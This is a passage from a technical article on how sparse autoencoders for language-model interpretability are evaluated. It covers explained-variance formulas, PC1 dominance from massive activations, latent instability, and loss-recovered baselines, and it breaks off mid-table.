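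A converged SAE should have little constant error on its training data, because its decoder bias can remove it. The gap between (a) and (e) is therefore more likely early in training, on a different kind of text, or when someone loads an SAE incorrectly. For instance, if an SAE was trained on centred activations and the evaluation code doesn't add the mean back, (e) will not show the error, even though the language model still receives the offset when the code splices in the reconstruction.

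The mean can come from the current batch or from a larger dataset. A batch's own mean minimises its total squared distance, so using it can only shrink the denominator and lower the score. For *B* independent tokens, it multiplies the denominator by 1 − 1/*B* on average. The reduction is negligible for 4,096 tokens and about 3% for 32, and with a single token the denominator is zero. The effect is larger when all the tokens come from one document, because they resemble each other and lie closer to their shared mean than to the dataset's.

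### A clustering result that changed with the formula

Stefan Heimersheim, a research scientist at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, encountered two of these differences in one experiment, which tested whether SAEs score well simply because activations fall into clusters. If so, high explained variance would be weak evidence that activations are sums of sparse features.

Heimersheim compared SAEs with K-means clustering, which finds a fixed number of centre points and replaces each activation with the nearest one. This resembles an SAE with an L0 of 1. He used 4,096 and 16,384 clusters on layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70m, to match the number of latents in published SAEs. The SAEs' scores came from Neuronpedia. Clustering seemed to explain up to 90% of the variance, and only SAEs with an L0 above 100 matched it.

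Josh Engels, another researcher, tried to reproduce this and could explain only 60%. With Heimersheim's FVU code the figure rose to 72%, which pointed to the formula as one cause. The code had left out the mean. Heimersheim then published logs with both versions of the score, including these four:

| Layer | Clusters | Without subtracting the mean | With the mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4,096 | 88.9% | 85.7% |
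| 3 | 16,384 | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| 4 | 4,096 | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| 4 | 16,384 | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The logs closely fit the relation between (a) and (d). The uncentred FVU is 0.70 times the centred FVU in both layer 4 rows and 0.78 times in both layer 3 rows. The mean therefore makes up about 30% of the average squared length of the activations at layer 4 and 22% at layer 3. Always predicting the mean would have scored those percentages under (d).

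Heimersheim considered the missing mean a minor problem and the mismatch between formulas a major one. SAEBench, the source of the SAE scores on Neuronpedia, used formula (b), while the clustering scores used totals. When every point used the same definition, clustering explained 72% to 87% of the variance, comparable to basic SAEs but below better ones, which often exceed 90%. Heimersheim concluded that the corrected result was evidence neither for nor against SAEs. Engels found a similar gap on GPT-2 small, where about 3,000 clusters explained roughly 87% and an SAE with 32 active latents explained about 95%.

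A short calculation shows why mixing the formulas favoured clustering. Suppose an SAE's squared error on a token is unrelated to the token's distance from the mean. Then

$$\text{FVU}_{b} = \text{FVU}_{a}\cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2\right]\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2}\right]$$

The last two factors depend only on the activations, and their product is never below 1. Formula (b) then gives every SAE a lower score than (a) does, and switching from (a) to (b) multiplies the FVUs of all SAEs at one layer by the same factor. Heimersheim observed nearly this pattern in a set of SAEs, where the two FVUs were approximately proportional, with a different ratio at each of the two layers. Comparisons among those SAEs are therefore valid under either formula as long as everyone uses the same one, but comparing a clustering score from (a) with an SAE score from (b) may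 be misleading.

### Bug or alternative definition?

Heimersheim publicly warned about the two formulas, and readers disagreed about whether (b) counted as a definition. One commenter doubted that anyone had chosen it on purpose, since it isn't a fraction of the variance and its denominators can be zero or close to zero. The commenter also pointed to a line in SAELens' evaluation code that seemed to sum the numerator and denominator separately, as (a) requires.

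Heimersheim replied that the sum in the code ran over the entries of each vector, not over tokens. The code then divided the sums and averaged the ratios in a later line, which makes it formula (b). The two readings are easy to confuse because both formulas contain the same two sums of squares and differ only in the order of dividing and averaging.

Heimersheim had the impression that people regarded the two formulas as alternatives, although (b) seemed less principled. Neither Heimersheim nor the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq could name a natural quantity that (b) measures. The closest description was an average of the relative improvement on each token over predicting the mean.

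That average could be useful, for example if a few tokens far from the mean dominate the total and a researcher cares about typical ones. But the commenter was right that it isn't a fraction of variance, and logging it as "explained variance" encourages the comparison that went wrong. A name such as "mean per-token R²" would avoid this. A median over tokens would be safer still, because one token near the mean can't distort it much.

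Heimersheim also contacted SAEBench's developers about changing the formula or offering both, so a score's meaning can depend on when someone computed it. According to the *SAE Bench* package page, the code will keep changing as libraries such as SAELens do, but a separate frozen branch reproduces the paper's results. SAELens can change quickly. The piwheels index of Python packages lists version 6.0.0 of *sae-lens* on 14 July 2025 and three more releases in the following four days. A paper's stated protocol does not establish which formula it used either. Brzozowski and Chung follow SAEBench's protocol but print formula (a), so their scores may not be comparable with those Heimersheim examined.

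Researchers who report explained variance should therefore give the formula and the software version. Anyone unsure which formula a function uses can run it on the four tokens above. A result of 98.5% indicates (a) or (e), 74.5% indicates (b), and 99.5% indicates (d). If the result is 98.5%, changing the third entry of every reconstruction to 12 and running the function again distinguishes (a) from (e).

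### Raw squared error

Training code often logs mean squared error (MSE) as well. The usual definition for vectors sums the squared error over dimensions and averages over tokens, but many implementations also average over dimensions. In their 2024 exchange, Marks pointed out that both researchers' code did this, which made Bloom's values 768 times smaller than under the usual definition and Marks's 512 times smaller. Marks warned that such values look deceptively low and suggested reporting explained variance instead.

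Even with one convention, MSE depends on the scale of the activations. In *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, the SAE for the larger model had a higher MSE than the SAE for the smaller one (0.1575 against 0.0854), but also a higher R² (0.961 against 0.807). Dividing each MSE by the unexplained fraction, 1 − R², gives the variance of the activations, which is about nine times as large for the larger model, so its error is smaller relative to the variance.

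These conventions also affect training, because the loss adds the squared error to the sparsity penalty. Averaging the error over *n* dimensions makes it *n* times smaller, so the penalty coefficient has to be *n* times smaller to keep the same balance. Wright and Sharkey's coefficient of 0.002, for instance, applied to an error averaged over 512 dimensions, and the equivalent for a summed error would be 1.024. Someone who copies a coefficient from a paper without checking the convention could get an SAE with a very different L0.

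Bloom's training code also divided the squared error by the variance of the activations, estimated from the batch. This makes the logged error easier to compare across layers, but Marks objected to its effect on training. Suppose a later layer has the same structure as an earlier one, but every activation is ten times as large. An SAE that scales its latents to match has an L1 penalty ten times as large, and the balance then depends on the error term:

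| Error term | Change in error term | Relative weight of the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 100 times larger | 10 times lower |
| Squared error divided by variance | none | 10 times higher |
| Unsquared error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖ | 10 times larger | unchanged |

Dividing the error by variance makes the same coefficient enforce more sparsity where activations are larger. Marks prefers the unsquared error, which *dictionary_learning* used at the time, because both loss terms then grow together. Marks noted that the learning rate may still need adjusting. An SAE trained on unsquared error also optimises something slightly different from explained variance, because unsquared error penalises large errors on a few tokens less than squared error does.

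The problem arises in practice because activations differ in scale between layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* shows that the mean and spread of residual-stream vector lengths in GPT-2 small change from layer to layer, and reports similar effects in LLaMA-2 and Gemma. Sparsity also differed greatly across layers in the same training run. The post argues that a penalty coefficient should have the same effect at every layer, which requires rescaling the activations first.

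### Normalised error and rescaled activations

Gao and colleagues report a normalised MSE, which is the SAE's error divided by the error of always predicting the mean activation. This is the FVU of formula (a), so a normalised MSE of 0.3 corresponds to an explained variance of 70%. In their fit to training runs on GPT-4, normalised MSE levels off at 0.09 as compute grows, which would limit explained variance to 91% for those runs.

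But these percentages describe rescaled activations. Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each vector's entries and scale the vector to length one before passing it to the SAE, and they compute errors on the rescaled vectors. This per-vector average is different from the dataset mean μ, which the baseline still uses.

Rescaling changes how much each token counts. If we drop the third dimension from the four-token example, so that the mean is zero, and scale each token to length one, every token has a squared distance of 1 from the mean. If the SAE makes the same relative errors as before, the squared errors become 0.01, 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5. Formula (a) now gives 74.5%, the same as (b) gave on the original tokens. With real activations the mean isn't zero and the match is only approximate, but long vectors still lose their extra weight. The SAE also no longer has to reproduce a token's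 length, which may have been a large part of the original variance. A normalised MSE from Gao and colleagues therefore isn't directly comparable with an FVU on raw activations, even though both use totals.

*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) also scales each token to length one, and it reports both MSE and explained variance, so the two can be checked for consistency. If both numbers come from the same tokens and explained variance follows (a), MSE divided by one minus explained variance should equal the variance of the activations, regardless of the SAE. For the paper's TopK SAE with 32 active latents on Llama 3.1 8B, this gives 0.406 / 0.495, or 0.82. Across all six SAEs listed for that model, the result is between 0.81 and 0.86.

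For vectors of length one, the variance is one minus the squared length of their mean, so values just below 1 are plausible. These values also suggest that the MSE is summed over dimensions, because averaging over Llama's 4,096 dimensions would have made it thousands of times smaller. The spread of about 5% is too large to come from rounding alone, so Chaudhry and colleagues may have measured the two quantities on different batches or used a formula other than (a).

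Gao and colleagues call comparisons of MSE across widths unfair because wider SAEs have an advantage at equal L0, and normalising the error doesn't remove that advantage.

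## When a few directions dominate explained variance

Explained variance weights each direction in activation space by how much the activations vary along it. In the middle layers of many language models, a single direction accounts for more than 90% of the variance. An SAE that reproduces that direction can then score close to 100% even if it reconstructs everything else only moderately well.

### Massive activations

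The dominant direction comes from a few extremely large values. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, fed short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and examined a middle layer of its residual stream. At most four of the roughly 40,000 values were far larger than the rest. The largest was above 2,600, while the median magnitude was 0.2. They call such values massive activations, where an "activation" is one entry of a vector at one token position. Their loose criterion is a magnitude above 100 and at least around 1,000 times the median.

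Massive activations appear in the same few entries of the vector regardless of the text, and at very few tokens. In GPT-2 and LLaMA2-13B, they appear only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B, they also appear at the first full stop or line break, and in Mixtral-8x7B, at some words such as "and" and "of" as well. They usually emerge abruptly in an early layer and fade in the last few layers. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that their direction stays stable once they form.

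The model depends on these values, but they carry little information about the text and work like constants stored at uninformative tokens. When Sun and colleagues set LLaMA2-7B's massive activations to zero, its average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average over 100 texts left accuracy at 69%.

The first principal component (PC1) is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Tokens with massive activations all lie far from the mean in nearly the same direction, so even a few can determine PC1. Suppose 1% of tokens have vectors of length 3,000 along one direction, and the other 99% have vectors of length 100 that average to zero and vary only in other directions. The variance along the first direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 3,000², or 89,100. All other directions together have a variance of 0.99 × 100², or 9,900, so PC1 accounts for 90% of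 the total variance.

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) prove a similar result for vectors without the mean subtracted. If the first token's squared length is *c* times the sum of the squared lengths of all other tokens, one direction must hold at least *c*/(*c* + 1) of the total squared length. With a first token 100 times as long as each of 127 others, *c* is about 79 and the share is at least 98.7%. They also tested the cause in LLaMA3 8B by removing what the first layer's MLP adds to the first token. That token's vector then stayed at most twice as long as the others, and most of the concentration disappeared.

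### The dominance factor

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, work out what this does to the FVU. They split each error vector into a part along PC1 and a part perpendicular to it. The squared lengths of the two parts add up to the squared length of the whole, and the same holds for each activation's distance from the mean. If *w*₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then

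$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

An SAE trained on squared error gains most by getting PC1 right. In Delisle and Tan's SAEs, error along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total, so the first term nearly vanishes:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total}}}{1-w_1}$$

They call 1/(1 − *w*₁) the dominance factor. It is 10 when PC1 holds 90% of the variance and 100 when it holds 99%.

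Delisle and Tan studied ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. For each, they trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the output of the middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text in passages of at most 128 tokens. The SAEs were small, with four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries. The table gives results on held-out text for six of the models.

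| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Unexplained outside PC1 | Ratio of the two FVUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% | 892 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

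The Qwen SAE has the highest explained variance of the six but the worst reconstruction outside PC1. An SAE that reproduced PC1 exactly and output the mean in every other direction would score *w*₁, which is 99.89% for Qwen. The trained SAE scores 99.96%, only 0.07 percentage points higher.

The distortion also varies between layers of the same model. In Pythia-160M, PC1 accounts for 10% of the variance after the first layer, 93% after the fourth and 45% after the eleventh. Explained variance can therefore rise or fall with depth even when the SAEs reconstruct the other directions equally well.

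Ignoring PC1 altogether would be a mistake, because replacing its value with the overall average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 nats. But much of what PC1 contributes may be simple. When Delisle and Tan instead used the average for each token position, GPT-2's loss rose by only 0.004 nats and Llama-3.1-8B's did not change, although Qwen's still rose to 4.44. In GPT-2 and Llama, an SAE can therefore get most of its explained variance by recognising the first token of a passage. Logging the FVU outside PC1 next to the total would show this and requires only one stored direction and one projection per vector.

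### Leaving out the first token

If only the first token has massive activations, excluding it from the calculation solves the problem. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces PC1's share from 97% to 3% and the dominance factor from about 29 to 1.03. The same happens in GPT-2. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share falls only from 99.9% to 99.7% because other tokens also have massive activations, and the factor stays above 300.

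The remedy also depends on how the code prepares the text. Llama normally receives a special marker at the start of each passage. Without that marker, excluding the first position reduced PC1's share only from 98% to 91%. In Gemma-2-2B, with passages of up to 128 tokens, excluding the first position lowered the share from 77% to 67%, and excluding all special tokens lowered it to 15%.

Passage length also affects explained variance, because first tokens make up a smaller share of longer passages. Delisle and Tan found that a published SAE for Pythia-160M explained 97.6% of the variance on 128-token passages and 88.1% on 2,049-token passages. But outside PC1, the unexplained share was slightly lower for the long passages, at 17.8% compared with 19.4% for the short ones. Someone who compared only the overall scores would conclude that the SAE does worse on long passages.

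### Published SAEs

The effect is much smaller in many published SAEs, largely because of how their developers preprocess activations or select tokens. Delisle and Tan divided the FVU outside PC1 by the total FVU for several SAE collections. The median ratio was between 1.02 and 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. For Gemma Scope 2, Google's collection for the Gemma 3 models, it was 2.1, even though the evaluation left out start, end and padding tokens. One of its SAEs at a middle layer of Gemma-3-1B leaves 12.4% of all variance unexplained and 27.4% of the variance outside PC1.

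The ratio varies more than the medians show. Gemma Scope's ratio reaches 1.56 in the middle layer tested for Gemma-2-9B. OpenAI's SAEs work on vectors rescaled to length one, and for the same SAE the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors and 10.9 on the original ones.

Qwen Scope instead removed activations with extreme norms before training. The resulting SAEs reconstruct those tokens badly, and their explained variance depends heavily on whether the evaluation includes them. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, excluding 0.8% of tokens from the evaluation raised one SAE's explained variance from −2% to 76%. At layer 18, the same step lowered another SAE's explained variance from 77% to 67%. The dominance factor is less accurate when these tokens are included, because it assumes almost no error along PC1.

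Filtering the training data creates a further problem for splicing. Delisle and Tan trained a GPT-2 SAE without the longest vectors and then spliced its output into the model at every token. The model's loss was 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 when they used an SAE trained on all the vectors. Anyone who uses an SAE trained on filtered data should probably leave the original activations in place at tokens the filter would have removed.

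### Unstable latents at the top of the ranking

An SAE with high explained variance can also have unstable latents, meaning latents that don't reappear when the SAE is retrained with a different random seed. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the loss rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in another run. Across five models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no match in another run, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

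TopK limits how many latents fire but does not penalise large activations, so an SAE can reconstruct the component along PC1 in many equally good ways. One latent can point along PC1, or several can point partly along it and cancel in other directions. Suppose an activation has length *a* along PC1. Two latents can reproduce it exactly if they point at the same angle θ from PC1 on opposite sides and each has an activation of *a*/(2 cos θ). If θ is 80 degrees, removing both latents gives a squared error of *a*², but removing just one gives about 8.3*a*², because the other's sideways component no longer cancels. Each latent then appears very important, although the choice of pair was arbitrary.

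The trained SAEs fit this account. Each contained 38 to 106 latents partly aligned with PC1, and at most 2.6% of these recurred in other runs. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, removing only the components of the top 50 latents perpendicular to PC1, one latent at a time, did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole latents.

An L1 penalty discourages the roundabout solutions because they need larger activations. On GPT-2, a penalty raised the fraction of the top 50 latents that were shared from 6.4% to 94.9%. L0 only moved from 64.0 to 63.5, and explained variance stayed at 99.5%. A researcher could not have told from either metric which of the two SAEs had reproducible latents at the top of its ranking.

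The instability did not occur in the two Gemma models, where PC1 is less dominant, and it depends on how one measures importance. When Delisle and Tan replaced each non-zero activation with another non-zero value of the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 latents were shared, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's were.

### Removing the component before training

Delisle and Tan propose a fix called bypass. The code computes PC1 from the training activations and subtracts each activation's component along it. The SAE learns to reconstruct what remains. The code then adds back the original PC1 component and the mean, which the language model still needs, before splicing the result into the model.

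In the models where the top latents had been unusually unstable, bypass raised the shared fraction of the top 50 from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Unexplained variance outside PC1 fell by 34% in Qwen and by 1% to 5% in the other models tested. The loss increase from splicing fell by 44% in Qwen and by 11% or less in the others. Part of the gain comes from freeing latents to represent other directions. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1.

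Bypass transmits one extra number per token, which gives it a slight advantage in the comparison. With 63 active latents instead of 64, it kept 99% of the improvement outside PC1 in Qwen and 68% to 80% in three other models. With bypass, automated explanations of the top latents became more accurate in five models but less accurate in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Bypass also leaves PC1 unexplained, since no latent has to represent it.

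Bypass doesn't make the total explained variance more informative. For the Qwen SAE, it rises from 99.96% to 99.98%. The total can also favour the wrong SAE, as a comparison with whitening shows. Whitening rescales activations so that their principal components have more similar variances. On Qwen, it cut the error outside PC1 by 39% and lowered the loss after splicing from 2.505 to 2.465 nats, yet it made the total FVU 2.4 times as large. The FVU outside PC1 is also an imperfect guide. On GPT-2, whitening reduced it slightly, but the loss after splicing rose from 4.114 to 4.136.

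If retraining takes too much compute, one can exclude latents partly aligned with PC1 from the importance ranking. This removed fewer than 4% of live latents, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred in other runs.

### A larger model with a better score and a worse loss

Obi Ohagwu's February 2026 research log, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, describes a related failure when comparing models. Ohagwu trained TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at three depths and six values of *k*, with ten million tokens per SAE. At the middle layer with *k* = 8, the larger model had the higher R² (0.961 against 0.807), but splicing in the SAE raised its loss by about 76%, compared with 66% for the smaller model. The pattern was the same at all six values of *k*. The larger model's R² is higher at *k* = 8 because its activations have 18 times as much variance, summed over dimensions,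 while the squared error is only 3.7 times as large.

Ohagwu did not measure the FVU outside PC1, but it can be estimated from the logged participation ratio. This ratio is the square of the total variance divided by the sum of the squared variances along each principal component, and it equals 1 when one component holds all the variance. The 410M model's middle layer has a ratio of 1.18, which implies that PC1 holds about 92% of the variance. For the 70M model the ratio is 3.96, so PC1 holds between 25% and 50%. If both SAEs reproduced PC1 almost exactly, they left about half of the remaining variance unexplained in the larger model and 26% to 39% in the smaller one. This rough estimate agrees with the loss and reverses the order given by R².

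Two other metrics in the log also rated the larger model's reconstructions as worse. Cosine similarity compares the directions of *x* and *x̂*, and relative error is the length of *x* − *x̂* divided by the length of *x*. Both are averages over tokens, so a token with massive activations counts no more than any other. A separate run at *k* = 8 added a third model:

| Model | R² | Cosine similarity | Relative error | Loss increase after splicing |
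|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.810 | 0.856 | 0.506 | 63% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.485 | 67% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.961 | 0.809 | 0.574 | 73% |

Cosine similarity and relative error both correctly rank the 410M model last, but they also rank the 160M model first, even though splicing harmed it more than it harmed the 70M model. They are therefore useful cross-checks on R² but can't replace a test of the loss. Neither metric subtracts the mean, so a large mean shared by all tokens can make both look better than they should.

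The evidence that larger models do worse is weak. Ohagwu trained one seed per condition, and the 95% intervals for the loss increase at *k* = 8 overlap heavily (53% to 83% for the 70M model and 62% to 95% for the 410M model). The percentages also depend on each model's original loss. The loss score in the log isn't the standard one.

Short training may explain much of the difference. In the three-model run at *k* = 8, only 12% to 15% of latents ever fired on the evaluation text. When Ohagwu retrained the SAEs with *k* = 32 on 100 million tokens, the order reversed, and splicing raised the loss by 8% in the 410M model and 10% in the 70M model. Nobody has run the same check on both models at *k* = 8, where the original gap was largest. For the 70M model alone, training on 50 million tokens cut the loss increase from 66% to 33%, but R² rose only from 0.807 to 0.863, so R² was a poor guide to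 progress within a single model too.

### Directions that matter for the loss

Ohagwu gives a more general reason why reconstruction and loss can diverge. Let δ = *x̂* − *x* be the reconstruction error and *g* the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation. For a small error,

$$L(\hat{x}) - L(x) \approx g \cdot \delta$$

The loss changes only to the extent that the error δ points along *g*, but explained variance depends on the length of δ and not on *g*. Suppose activations have a variance of 99 along one direction and 1 along another, and the loss depends only on the second. An SAE that drops only the second direction explains 99% of the variance but loses all the information that affects the loss.

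Some directions in real models have high variance but little influence on the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, studied the first principal component (PC1) of activations before layer 10 of GPT-2, which points in nearly the same direction as the first token's outlier values. Replacing the PC1 component at all later positions with one from a different text changed the model's output less than doing the same to any other of the top 30 components. PC1 matters a great deal at the first token and hardly at all elsewhere, but squared error rewards an SAE for reproducing it at every position.

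Some of the harmful error seems to lie in only a few directions. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly fine-tuned SAEs trained on squared error to also match the model's output. This reduced the loss increase from splicing by 20% to 50%. An adapter that could change the reconstruction in only two directions achieved more than half of the full benefit.

Measuring sensitivity directly can predict effects on the output very well. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) reports a test on one SAE at layer 12 of Pythia-410M, the layer Ohagwu used. Across 303 cases of setting a latent to zero, a sensitivity-based estimate had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the actual change in output, compared with 0.896 for the size of the latent's activation. The estimate uses a second-order formula that, like Ohagwu's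 first-order one, is most reliable for small changes. The gradient argument therefore explains why R² and loss can disagree, but it can't predict an increase as large as 76%, because with *k* = 8 the reconstruction error in Pythia-410M was more than half as long as the activation itself.

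## Loss recovered and the choice of baseline

Unlike explained variance, loss recovered directly measures how much worse the language model's predictions get when the SAE's output replaces the original activation. It compares the losses from three passes over the same text. *L*_original is the loss of the unchanged model, and *L*_spliced is the loss with the SAE's output in place of the activation. *L*_ablated is the loss with the activation replaced by a vector that carries no information about the text, usually zero or the mean activation.

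The score is the share of the ablation damage that the SAE avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{spliced}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{spliced}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Loss recovered is 100% if splicing in the SAE leaves the loss unchanged and 0% if splicing raises the loss as much as ablation does. It is negative if splicing raises the loss more than ablation does.

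Only the spliced pass involves the SAE, so if the evaluation text stays the same throughout a training run, the code can compute the other two losses once and reuse them. If the text changes, the code has to repeat all three passes, because some text is much harder to predict than other text.

Suppose a model has an original loss of 3.3 nats and a spliced loss of 3.5. The score depends on what ablation does:

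| Ablation | Ablated loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 12 | 8.5 / 8.7 | 97.7% |
| Mean ablation | 7 | 3.5 / 3.7 | 94.6% |
| Either kind, at a site where ablation costs little | 3.6 | 0.1 / 0.3 | 33% |

The damage is 0.2 nats in every row, which means that the typical probability of the right token falls by 18%.

### Why zero ablation does so much damage in the residual stream

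Later layers get all their information about the text from the residual stream, so zeroing it at every position removes everything the model has computed so far. Zeroing the output of one MLP or attention block removes only one of the terms summed in the stream.

In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues list the losses of Gemma-7B before and after zero ablation. The original loss is 2.54 nats. Subtracting it gives the loss that each ablation adds:

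| Layer | MLP output | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 13.61 |
| 13 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 27.82 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 17.05 |
| 27 | 23.57 | 0.54 | 9.91 |

A model that gave all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 256,000, or 12.45 nats. Zeroing the residual stream after layer 27, the last layer, produces almost exactly that loss. Zeroing it at the other three layers produces a loss between 16 and 30 nats, so the model must be giving the right tokens less probability than a uniform guess would.

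Part of the damage from zero ablation comes from using zero as the replacement value. Residual-stream activations often have a mean far from zero, and zeroing them also removes the massive activations that many models depend on. Each layer starts by rescaling its input to a standard size, but a vector of zeros cannot be rescaled to that size. Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the activations and removes only what varies between tokens, so it usually does less damage.

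Mean ablation is still a weak baseline in the residual stream. If every position holds the same vector, attention can only combine identical inputs, so the model makes the same prediction everywhere. At best, that prediction matches how often each token occurs. Recovering 90% of the loss relative to mean ablation therefore shows only that an SAE does much better than a baseline that is no better than predicting from token frequencies.

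### Arguments for and against using the mean

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider mean ablation better justified than zero ablation, although they use zero ablation in their own results. One reason is that in the limit where L0 reaches zero and no latents are active, an SAE can at best output the mean activation for every token. In the example above, this gives a spliced loss of 7 nats, so the loss recovered is 57% (5 / 8.7) against zero ablation but 0% against mean ablation.

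A drawback of mean ablation is that it requires choosing the data for the mean. A mean computed on Python code, for instance, still gives the later layers information that the text is Python. If this lowered the ablated loss on code from 7 to 6 nats, the example SAE's score would fall from 94.6% to 92.6%. The mean can also be a single vector or a separate vector for each position in the passage. Mean-ablation scores are hard to reproduce without these details, whereas zero ablation doesn't require these choices.

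### When the baseline only changes the scale

For one model, one site and one set of tokens, the original and ablated losses are constants. Every version of the score is then a linear function of the loss that the SAE adds, and one version converts directly into another:

$$1 - R_{\text{mean}} = \left(1 - R_{\text{zero}}\right)\cdot\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}{L_{\text{mean}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

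*R* is the loss recovered under each baseline. In the example, the last factor is 8.7 / 3.7, or 2.35, so an unrecovered share of 2.3% under zero ablation becomes 5.4% under mean ablation. As long as ablation raises the loss, the order of the SAEs is the same under either baseline. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that changing the baseline would relabel the vertical axis of their plots but leave every comparison between Gated and standard SAEs intact.

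The constants differ across layers, sites and models, so loss recovered can rank SAEs differently from added loss. For example, two hypothetical SAEs on Gemma-7B's residual stream might add 0.5 nats of loss at layer 13 and 0.2 nats at layer 27. With the zero-ablation losses above, the first scores 98.2% and the second 98.0%, even though the first adds two and a half times as much loss.

The differences between kinds of site are larger still. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, a score of 99% corresponds to an added loss of 0.28 nats in the residual stream but only 0.0005 nats at the MLP output. As one would expect, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that their residual-stream SAEs tended to score much higher than their MLP and attention SAEs, but this gap is not evidence that the residual stream is easier to reconstruct.

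Joseph Bloom gave a similar warning when he released SAEs for GPT-2 small's residual stream. According to *GPT2 Small Residual Stream Sparse AutoEncoders*, the loss recovered score makes these SAEs look better than they are, because researchers first used its ablation baseline for MLP SAEs, which it suits better.

### The exchange under the Gated SAE post

In 2024, readers questioned loss recovered in comments on the post announcing Gated SAEs. Leo Gao asked why zero ablation should be the baseline. In Gao's experiments, zero ablation drastically increased the model's loss, so recovering 90% of that increase might not mean much. Gao guessed that GPT-2 would recover about 90% of GPT-4's loss by this measure, although it has a tiny fraction of GPT-4's capabilities.

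Arithmetic supports the guess. If a strong model has a loss of 2 nats, a weak one has a loss of 3.3 and zero ablation gives 12, the weak model's loss recovered is (12 − 3.3) / (12 − 2), or 87%.

Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, agreed that the baseline was sketchy and preferred mean ablation, especially for the residual stream, but thought the problem was irrelevant to the paper's conclusions because the paper compared two kinds of SAE at the same sites. Another author said they used zero ablation because it kept the results comparable with Anthropic's earlier work and was easier to explain than mean ablation, which requires specifying a dataset. The next version of the paper added the underlying losses so that readers could rescale the scores.

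This defence is sound for the paper's main claim, which depends only on how the SAEs rank at each site. It doesn't address Gao's objection to reading 90% as an absolute measure of quality, and neither author tried to defend that reading.

Gao suggested measuring instead how much less compute it would take to train an ordinary model that predicts text as well as the spliced one. Nanda liked the idea but thought the required curves would be hard to fit precisely enough. The other author objected that the measure requires information about smaller models and doesn't transfer well between sites. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute to train compared with the large one, and that many model families already include them. Gao added that any measure based on reconstruction has trouble transferring, because different sites carry different information. The other author then withdrew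 the objection about transfer, since one could also rescale the compute measure by an ablation baseline.

### Loss as equivalent training compute

To apply Gao's proposal, researchers take a family of models with the same design and training data but different amounts of training compute. They fit a curve of loss against compute, find the point on the curve where the loss equals *L*_spliced, and divide the compute at that point by the original model's training compute.

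In 2024, Gao and colleagues spliced the reconstruction from their SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4, and the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when zero ablation was the baseline. If zeroing the residual stream added about 10 nats to the loss, as it did at Gemma-7B's last layer, the missing 1.8% would be about 0.18 nats.

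The two figures differ so much because large increases in compute buy small reductions in loss. An invented curve shows the effect:

$$L(C) = 1.7 + 1.6\,C^{-0.15}$$

Here *C* is training compute relative to a weak model, and 1.7 nats is the loss that no amount of compute can get below. The next table compares the weak model with a much stronger one on the same curve. In both, splicing in the autoencoder adds 0.2 nats to the loss, and zero ablation gives a loss of 12 nats.

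| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Relative training compute | 1 | about 70,000 |
| Original loss | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Spliced loss | 3.5 | 2.2 |
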